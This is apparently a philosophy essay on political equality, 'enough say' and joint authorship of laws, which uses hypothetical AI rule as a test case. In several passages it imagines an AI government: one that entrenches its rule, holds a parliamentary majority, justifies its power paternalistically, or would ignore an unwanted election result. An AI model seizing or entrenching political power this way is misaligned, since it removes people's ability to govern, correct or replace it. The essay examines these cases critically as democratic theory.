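Kolodny thinks people need an equal opportunity for influence, whether or not they use it. Most political philosophers who care about political equality agree. Wodak (2024) disagrees in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, arguing that the influence people actually have matters too.

Wodak's main example comes from Australia, where voting is compulsory. In 1962 a law gave First Nations adults the right to vote in federal elections. The interior minister, Gordon Freeth, said it would show the world that they enjoyed "complete political equality". But the law exempted them from other citizens' duty to enrol. Historians whom Wodak cites say that legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment but feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters seemed to influence an election. About 95% of enrolled Australians voted in each federal election of the period. Reliable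 figures for First Nations citizens are scarce, but several scholars believe that far fewer of them took part because of the exemption, which lasted until 1983.

Wodak argues that the exemption from compulsory voting gave First Nations citizens less influence without giving them less opportunity. They could choose whether to vote, while other citizens faced a fine for staying at home, so if anything the others had worse options. Yet First Nations citizens were clearly the ones with a complaint, even though they had no less voting power by the usual measures, which ignore how likely a person is to vote.

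A defender of equal opportunity could say that the exemption was racist but didn't make anyone politically unequal. Wodak replies that the exempt citizens would still have had a complaint if the government had chosen them at random. It isn't obvious that they would. Courts choose jurors at random, so only some citizens get to influence verdicts, but people who never serve on a jury rarely feel like lesser citizens.

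Kolodny could also explain the Australian case without giving up his theory. Wodak himself points out that a state that requires people to vote tells them that their votes are important. The Australian government told this to everyone except First Nations citizens, which is the kind of undeserved difference in respect that Kolodny counts as inferiority.

Wodak is more persuasive about people who don't vote because they aren't interested. He cites research which finds that non-voters mostly lack motivation, and he argues that poverty often destroys it by making people feel alienated from politics. Non-voters are also more likely than voters to be poor. Defenders of equal opportunity ask why it should matter if Julian, who loves politics, has more influence than Sandy, who would rather develop his psychic powers. But if a state neglects people until they give up on it, their freedom to vote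 is a poor excuse for their lack of influence.

His view implies that political equality under AI rule takes more than an opportunity to replace the AI. Suppose an AI's constitution lets people replace it by referendum if a tenth of them ask for one, and in eighty years nobody has organised a petition. If only opportunity matters, these people have everything that political equality requires. Their actual influence is also equal, since none of them has any. But Wodak thinks the state must treat its citizens as equal co-authors of the law, and these people play no part in writing it.

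He compares the state to a research assistant who works for two co-authors, one of whom has lost interest in the project. The assistant should ask the silent co-author what she thinks instead of simply following the other's instructions. An AI government would likewise have to ask people what they wanted, and perhaps require them to vote, rather than take eighty years of silence as permission to carry on.

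Still, an unused right can be valuable, just as a fire escape is valuable in a building that never catches fire. If the AI began to treat people badly, they could vote to replace it. But an opportunity may need some use to remain real, because after eighty years few of them would know how to organise a campaign or what to put in the AI's place.

The skeptic can use Wodak's view to support her own. More than a third of eligible Americans did not vote in the 2024 presidential election, so if actual influence is what counts, she can argue that AI rule would take very little of it from them. Wodak would answer that the state already fails these people by not doing more to get them to vote, and that an AI would make this failure permanent if it stopped them from ever voting.

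### Having enough say

In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) think that political philosophers have concentrated too much on equality. They propose that each person should have *enough* say, though not necessarily an equal say.

In practice, the two standards usually require the same thing. Bengtson and Nielsen call political influence a positional good, meaning that its value to you depends on how much other people have. A person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but has very little say if everyone else has two. If two people vote on how to divide a cake and one has 51% of the votes, the other's 49% gives them no more control over the result than 1% would. So people will normally have enough say only if they have about the same amount.

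The difference between the standards becomes clear in some simple cases:

| Votes | If people need an equal say | If people need enough say |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a vote | As good as one vote each | Nobody has enough |
| Everyone has one | Satisfactory | Everyone has enough |
| Everyone has one, except one person who has two | Unequal | Perhaps everyone has enough |
| Everyone has two, except one person who has one | Just as unequal | One person has too little |

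Bengtson and Nielsen think that everyone having a vote is plainly better than nobody having one, and that equality alone can't explain why. An egalitarian could add that people should have some influence as well as equal influence. They reply that an egalitarian who adds this concedes their point, because the addition is about how much influence people have, not how it compares with other people's.

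People under AI rule would be in the position described in the first row. They would still have a complaint about having too little say even if they were all equally powerless, whether or not the AI was a person. Someone who lived under the deity's algorithm would also have too little say.

Bengtson and Nielsen also think that people need enough of several different things, and that having more than enough well-being can't make up for too little political influence. If they are right, the skeptic is offering people the wrong kind of compensation. But they assume this more than they argue for it, and some people would reject it. A poor and seriously ill woman might gladly exchange her vote for money and good health, and it isn't obvious that she would be making a mistake.

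### Whether anyone has enough now

The skeptic's best response is to ask whether anyone has enough say today. Bengtson and Nielsen consider a similar objection, in which a democracy keeps growing and gives each new member one vote. Everyone's say remains equal, but each vote has less effect as the democracy grows, as in Rousseau's example, until perhaps nobody has enough say. They reply that there may be reasonable limits to how large a self-governing people can be, but they don't say what those limits are. They also concede that today's democracies may not give everyone enough say, because some people have much more informal influence than others.

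India had about 970 million registered voters in 2024 and Iceland about 270,000, so an Icelander's share of the national vote was about 3,600 times as large as an Indian's. If an Indian voter's share is too small, she already lacks a sufficient say, and AI rule can't take one from her. The skeptic would then have lost the argument about the first step but could still rely on the second, that ordinary people have almost no power now.

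If "enough" say means a noticeable personal effect on national policy, hardly anyone except a few rulers has ever had it. Mill's standard was more modest: the state should give people reasons for what it requires of them, ask for their consent and give weight to their opinions. By roughly that standard, an Indian who voted in 2024, when the electorate took away the governing party's majority, had enough say, or close to it. A Chinese farmer does not have enough now, and under AI rule neither of them would. Mill's standard is more sensible for large countries because it doesn't measure a person's individual influence, and a vote is worth having only as part of a count that can remove a government.

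Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he did not think opinions should count equally. He said that only a peculiar kind of fool would take offence at this, but that anyone could feel insulted at being made a nobody. He also insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. So he might have been willing to give a wise AI 40% of the votes in a parliament, where it would need only about a sixth of the human members to agree with it to get its way. With 51%, it would need none of them, and the humans would be like the person with 49% of the votes on how to divide the cake.

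An AI might also give people a lot of influence without giving them any votes. It could ask everyone's opinion each week and adjust the laws in response, and one person's answers might well change more than her vote in a national election does now. *On Having an Equal Say* gives a reason to think that this would not fully replace a vote. An expert witness at a trial may influence the verdict more than any juror, but only the jurors have the authority to decide it. Even if the AI listened carefully, the people it consulted would, like the witness, have influence but no authority to decide.

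## Shared authorship of common institutions

Jurors decide a verdict together, and each can say afterwards that it was partly her doing. Many citizens would like to say the same about their country's laws, but it is hard to explain how they could. Each person claims the right to run her own affairs, yet no individual citizen controls the laws she lives under. The people as a whole may control them, but it isn't obvious how that helps any one citizen run her own affairs.

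Kolodny and Brennan conclude that having a say is not self-government. If the whole country voted on whom you should marry, and you had one vote in 300 million, you would hardly say you had chosen your husband. Some philosophers treat the people as a single agent, which governs itself when the state carries out its will. But then the self-government belongs to that agent and not to each citizen, just as a company's independence doesn't make an employee independent, even if she is glad of it.

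In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl, who imagined the deity's perfect algorithm, say they think people would lose *joint authorship* if the algorithm replaced a legislature, even though the laws would improve and everyone would be equally powerless. People have joint authorship of an outcome when it expresses intentions they share, though none of them settled it alone.

### A choir's constitution

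Suppose twenty-five people start a choir and write a constitution for it. Eighteen vote for a rule that anyone may join without an audition, and seven vote against. Thirteen votes would have been enough, so nobody's vote was decisive. Lovett and Zuehl would still call the eighteen the rule's joint authors if they shared an intention. They adapt their account of shared intentions from the philosopher Michael Bratman:

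1. Each of the eighteen aims for them to open the choir to everyone together.
2. Each plans to do some part of this, and their plans fit together. One drafts the rule, another argues for it at the meeting, and all of them vote for it.
3. Most of them are willing to do their part only if they think enough of the others will do theirs. A singer who learned that she had just two allies would drop the idea.

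Many theories also require everyone to know all this about everyone else. Lovett and Zuehl think this is too demanding for large groups, but leave open what weaker condition should replace it.

The shared intention must also bring about the rule. If a donor had imposed the same rule in return for the use of his hall, the singers might like it just as much, but it would express his intention. Even an intention that causes the outcome may not be enough if it does so in a strange way. Lovett and Zuehl doubt, for example, that people author an outcome if a third party constantly arranges the world to fit whatever they jointly intend.

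Joint authors also need real alternatives. In Lovett and Zuehl's example, the conscripted labourers who built the pyramids could not have decided to build cubes instead or go back to their farms, because anyone who tried to organise the others would have been executed. The labourers were therefore not joint authors of the pyramids, even if some were proud of them.

It is less clear why shared authorship should matter to the individual. Lovett and Zuehl start from the idea that it is good to have a career and a partner you chose yourself, even if somebody else would have chosen equally well. They then point to good things that people can only shape together. Neither partner in a marriage settles alone what they expect of each other, and no member of a jazz quartet controls how the music sounds, but each person gains by helping to shape the marriage or the music. This argument appeals to intuition,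 and they offer little else to a reader who doesn't share it. But the benefit does go to each musician, not to the quartet as a separate agent.

### From twenty-five people to 250 million

In a group ten million times the size of the choir, 180 million people might vote for a public pension and 70 million against. Constant would say that each voter was lost in the multitude, because each has only a tiny share of the decision.

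Lovett and Zuehl reply that this objection assumes you are an author only in proportion to your own influence. They think authorship depends on how much the *shared* intention contributed. An intention that 180 million people share is no weaker for being so widely held, and it greatly affects policy because so many people hold it. Each person does need some influence of her own, but it can be very small, like that of one atom in a brick that breaks a window. A voter on the winning side has that much, since she is a partial cause in the same sense as each of the three assassins.

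Unlike Wodak, Lovett and Zuehl don't require joint authors to have equal power. They think people could jointly author their laws even if the educated had extra votes, as Mill proposed.

Their main political example is Social Security, the American public pension scheme. They ask us to imagine that many Democrats in 1932 aimed to create it together and voted for Franklin Roosevelt as their part in this. His party won large majorities in Congress in 1934 and passed the law in 1935, so these voters would be its joint authors. The real voters of 1932 fit the example less well, because the party's platform that year proposed old-age insurance under state laws, and most people were voting about the Depression. The voters of 1936 have a better claim to shared authorship, because Roosevelt's opponent, Alf Landon, attacked the new scheme and lost 46 of the 48 states. Many of the people who voted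 against Landon could have intended to act together to keep the scheme, and their votes did keep it.

If it doesn't matter that your share in a decision is small, it may seem that you shouldn't object to a national vote on whom you marry. Lovett and Zuehl answer that you would often lose the vote, and then you would not be an author of your marriage. Even if you won, your authorship would be fragile, because the majority would have chosen the same person even if you had preferred someone else. When you choose for yourself, the result follows your wishes whatever they are.

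This is a fair answer, but every voter's authorship of every law is fragile in the same way, so joint authorship seems to be a lesser good than running your own life. A skeptic could then propose a trade in which people give up their part in writing the laws, and an AI government frees them from poverty and dull jobs, giving them far more say over how they spend their days. Lovett and Zuehl's theory implies that people would lose something in this trade, but it doesn't specify how much.

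### The singers who lost

Lovett and Zuehl accept that the seven singers who wanted auditions did not intend the rule and so are not its authors. They also accept that people who are always in the minority have little share in self-government, and that a deeply divided society achieves less of it. This seems right for the black voters in the plebiscite on white supremacy, whose votes were as powerful as anyone's but never helped to produce a law they wanted.

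Most people who lose a vote are better off than that. They won some earlier votes, and much of what they won is still in force, because a new government changes only a small part of the law. People who lose on the details may also have won on the general policy. British voters who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can jointly intend that it should exist. The seven singers may also have helped write the rest of the constitution, including the rule that a majority decides.

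### Ignorant voters and persuasive politicians

Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, fears that most voters know too little to make very autonomous choices, like a graduate choosing between banking and philosophy who knows only that one involves money and the other involves books. In 1954 fewer than half of Americans could name even one branch of their government. Lovett cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who estimated how likely each voter would have been to support each presidential candidate from 1972 to 1992 if fully informed. Actual votes differed from these estimates by about 10 percentage points on average, and random votes would have differed by only 20.

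Lovett also thinks that people are less autonomous when others influence them through their irrationality. Before a presidential debate in October 2000, about 70% of Americans supported letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Al Gore opposed the idea in the debate, and almost all of his strongest supporters who learned of his position then adopted it. In another study, US state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on some issue. The letters changed people's opinions, but letters with more arguments were no more persuasive. If politicians create the public's intentions and then carry them out, it is doubtful that the public is the author of the result.

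Politicians can't always do this. George W. Bush had supported the investment plan in that debate, and in 2005 he toured the country to promote a version of it. Support fell, and Congress never voted on it. However, Democratic politicians were campaigning against him, so many voters may again have been following their party.

Lovett is inclined to think that these shortcomings seriously impair people's ability to rule themselves. He admits that this weakens one argument against giving more power to unelected experts, though equality may still be a reason not to. He therefore concedes a good deal to the skeptic, because if most voters barely author their laws now, AI rule would take little authorship from them. The research on responsiveness adds to the doubt, since people do not author policies they did nothing to bring about.

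But Lovett treats knowledge and independence as matters of degree, so voters who know a little can be authors to some extent, and they could learn more. Experts can't supply the authorship that voters lack, because when a central bank sets interest rates, the rates express the bank's will. Lovett and Zuehl add that people may have a claim to self-government even if they would use it poorly. Similarly, parents may owe their grown children the chance to decide for themselves, even if the decisions aren't truly the children's own.

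### Whether voters are part of the state

In April 2017 the United States dropped its most powerful non-nuclear bomb on Afghanistan. In *We the People*, the philosophers Collins and Lawford-Smith ask whether ordinary Americans were part of the agent that dropped it. One of them thinks the voters of a liberal democracy are usually part of the state when it acts, and the other thinks they usually aren't.

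They compare a state with a reading group. The group's members share a purpose, decide together which books to consider and which to read, and can each object. In a large democracy, officials make most decisions. The optimist of the pair replies that voters are like a newspaper editor who rarely rewrites an article, but whose power to do so keeps the journalists in check. The pessimist finds this kind of control too indirect. Both think that voters have a better claim to be part of the state if officials have little discretion and citizens listen to one another's reasons instead of merely counting votes. They agree that Swiss voters count as part of their state, partly because Switzerland holds referendums and elections every three months.

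Lovett and Zuehl's argument doesn't require voters to be part of the state. Collins and Lawford-Smith note that people can act jointly without forming a lasting collective agent, and the eighteen singers authored a rule without being the choir. But the bombing example shows that voters' authorship is uneven. Millions of Americans may share an intention to keep Social Security, but hardly anyone voted in 2016 intending to bomb that particular place. Voters' authorship is most plausible for broad policies that elections were about, and least plausible for decisions that officials made on their own.

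Authorship also brings responsibility. Collins and Lawford-Smith point out that someone can be to blame for a harm itself, rather than for merely allowing it, only if she is one of its authors, and even then she may have an excuse. A citizen who takes some credit for her country's pensions can't disown a war that she and others knowingly voted for. People under AI rule would escape this kind of blame, which might relieve some of them.

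### Colonies with good governments

About 173 million people had the right to vote in India's first general election after independence, held in 1951 and 1952. Each had gained a tiny share of power, yet most people believe that independence ended a serious wrong.

A skeptic can attribute much of this belief to how colonial governments treated people. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold of Belgium, officials held families hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, and up to half of the population died. But *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) distinguishes what is fundamentally wrong with colonialism from what is wrong with it *per se*. Imagining a colonial government that rules well helps answer the second question.

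Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, imagines that France overthrew the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexed the country, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same votes as everyone else. A Libyan would share power with 72 million others, instead of 6 million in an independent Libya. Her share would be much smaller, but no smaller than a German's or an American's. Stilz believes Libyans would still have a claim to their own state, and that neither bad government nor a lack of votes could explain it.

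Ireland was a real case of this kind. It elected members of the British Parliament from 1801 until 1922. By 1910 it was overrepresented, with about 15% of the seats and about 10% of the United Kingdom's population. Yet in 1918 most Irish constituencies elected Sinn Féin, a party that wanted independence and refused to sit in that Parliament.

Stilz explains these cases by distinguishing two interests people have in their institutions. As "takers" they benefit from good government, and as "makers" they have an interest in creating it together. A state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, obey laws and cooperate with officials. If they do this willingly, under a government that protects their basic rights, they can see the state as their common creation. Stilz compares the state to her university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected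 if the dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate she had wanted.

The three views of what people need from a government have different implications:

| Case | Good government only | Good government and an equal vote | Good government that people willingly support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold's Congo | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A well-run colony without votes | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong if its people reject it |
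| Libya as an equal part of France | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong if Libyans reject it |
| Comfortable AI rule without votes | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong if people reject it |

The philosopher Lea Ypi argues instead that colonialism is wrong because it denies the colonised equal and reciprocal terms of political association. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses a dilemma that Laura Valentini raised for this view. Ypi could mean that colonialism denies these terms to each individual, or that it denies them to the colonised as a single collective agent. If the wrong is that individuals never agreed to the association, most French citizens could make the same complaint about France. But if only a collective agent can have the complaint, it is unclear whether the account covers colonised people who had never formed one. This resembles the puzzle about self-government,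 and joint authorship suggests a similar answer, because people can share a political project without becoming a single agent.

It can be hard to say which people share an institution. Stilz thinks that individuals become a people by cooperating, for example in a national liberation movement, and denies that a people exists before its institutions. The political philosopher David Miller objects that theories like hers tacitly rely on the political identities they are meant to do without.

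Some evidence supports the skeptic. Albert Einstein reportedly said that he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, rather like his relationship with a life insurance company. Stilz accepts that if most people felt this way, the objection to a reformed empire would be much weaker, but she expects that most would protest against even a kindly annexation. Yet in 1995 voters in Bermuda, a prosperous British territory, rejected independence by about three to one. They already had their own elected parliament, though, and could change their minds later.

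Stilz's view is more favourable to AI rule than Lovett and Zuehl's. She doesn't think a state has to be fully democratic, so people could perhaps affirm an AI government if they were free to form and express dissenting opinions. But she also thinks citizens make a state by contributing to it. If machines did all the work of government and needed neither taxes nor cooperation, even contented citizens would be more like tourists. Stilz says Brazil's legal system is useful to her when she visits, but she would lose nothing if Argentina annexed the country and governed it equally well.

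An AI might also defend its rule by arguing that people would treat one another badly without it. Stilz allows temporary foreign rule over a people that can't yet maintain institutions that protect basic rights. But she says the coloniser must not judge whether this is the case, and she would leave that decision to an impartial international body. If AI systems governed the whole world, no such body would exist.

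### Whether humanity is an author

Humanity has no common legislature and few shared intentions. Nearly everyone wants the Earth not to be annihilated, but Collins and Lawford-Smith deny that this makes humanity a single agent, because people rarely act on that goal. Sharing the goal doesn't make people joint authors of the Earth's survival either, since most of them have no plan to contribute to it.

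Some global achievements have joint authors. The health workers who eradicated smallpox shared an aim, divided the work and relied on one another. A villager who accepted a vaccination only to protect herself helped them succeed, but she didn't share their intention. The eradication therefore had authors from many countries, but they were a small part of humanity.

A world parliament would not automatically change this. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, sees problems with the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in it, and with proposals to redraw political boundaries to match. Lovett and Zuehl point out that a large community contains every disagreement found in the smaller ones within it, and usually more. By that reasoning, joint authorship is hardest to achieve at the scale of the whole world.

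If authorship exists only within countries and smaller communities, humanity has never been the author of its own history, so AI rule can't take that authorship away, though it would deprive the Swiss of the authorship of Swiss law. The loss would also be very uneven. Lovett and Zuehl say that the Chinese Communist Party is the author of China's policies and that citizens outside the Party are not, so the Chinese farmer would lose little authorship of national policy, though he might lose some in his village.

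This suggests a compromise in which AI systems would handle only global dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and countries and towns would govern themselves. People might keep most of the authorship they have now. But British India shows how much can depend on the powers a ruler keeps. Elected ministries ran its provinces from 1937. In September 1939 the viceroy declared India at war with Germany without consulting them, and the ministries led by the Congress party resigned in protest.

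### If people voted for AI rule

Suppose everyone in the world calmly debates whether to let an AI govern, and everyone votes for it. People might then seem to share authorship of everything the AI did, because they chose it together.

Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar case, a small society whose elders make the decisions but would lose their position if people stopped supporting them. They say that its members share authorship of the elders' rule, but not of the elders' policies, unless the members determine those too. Similarly, people who could easily dismiss the AI would share authorship of its continued rule. To share authorship of its laws as well, they would have to choose the laws, perhaps by electing it to carry out a particular programme. The AI would then be closer to a civil servant than a ruler.

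Lovett and Zuehl insist that what people *actually* want must help to bring the laws about. They therefore reject the defence of legislatures chosen by lottery that ordinary citizens would support the same laws if they knew as much as the members. By the same reasoning, it would not be enough for the AI to work out what people would want if they were better informed.

If people vote irrevocably for AI rule, they share authorship of the handover but of little that follows. Lovett imagines a graduate who, just before choosing a career, takes a pill that makes her forget everything she has learned about banking and philosophy. Her choice of career is then less autonomous than it would have been, but Lovett thinks this detracts less from the autonomy of her whole life because she chose to take the pill. Something similar could be said of people who voted for permanent AI rule, but not of their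 grandchildren, who would live under what Lovett and Zuehl, following Thomas Jefferson, call the dead hand of the past.

Regular elections might not be enough to prevent this. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that elects a right-wing party, but where a foreign power would have launched a coup if the Communists had won. The voters get the government they wanted, but their joint authorship is impaired because they could not have had a Communist one. The same would be true if an AI held free elections but would have ignored one of the possible results. Voters who never chose that result might never find out.
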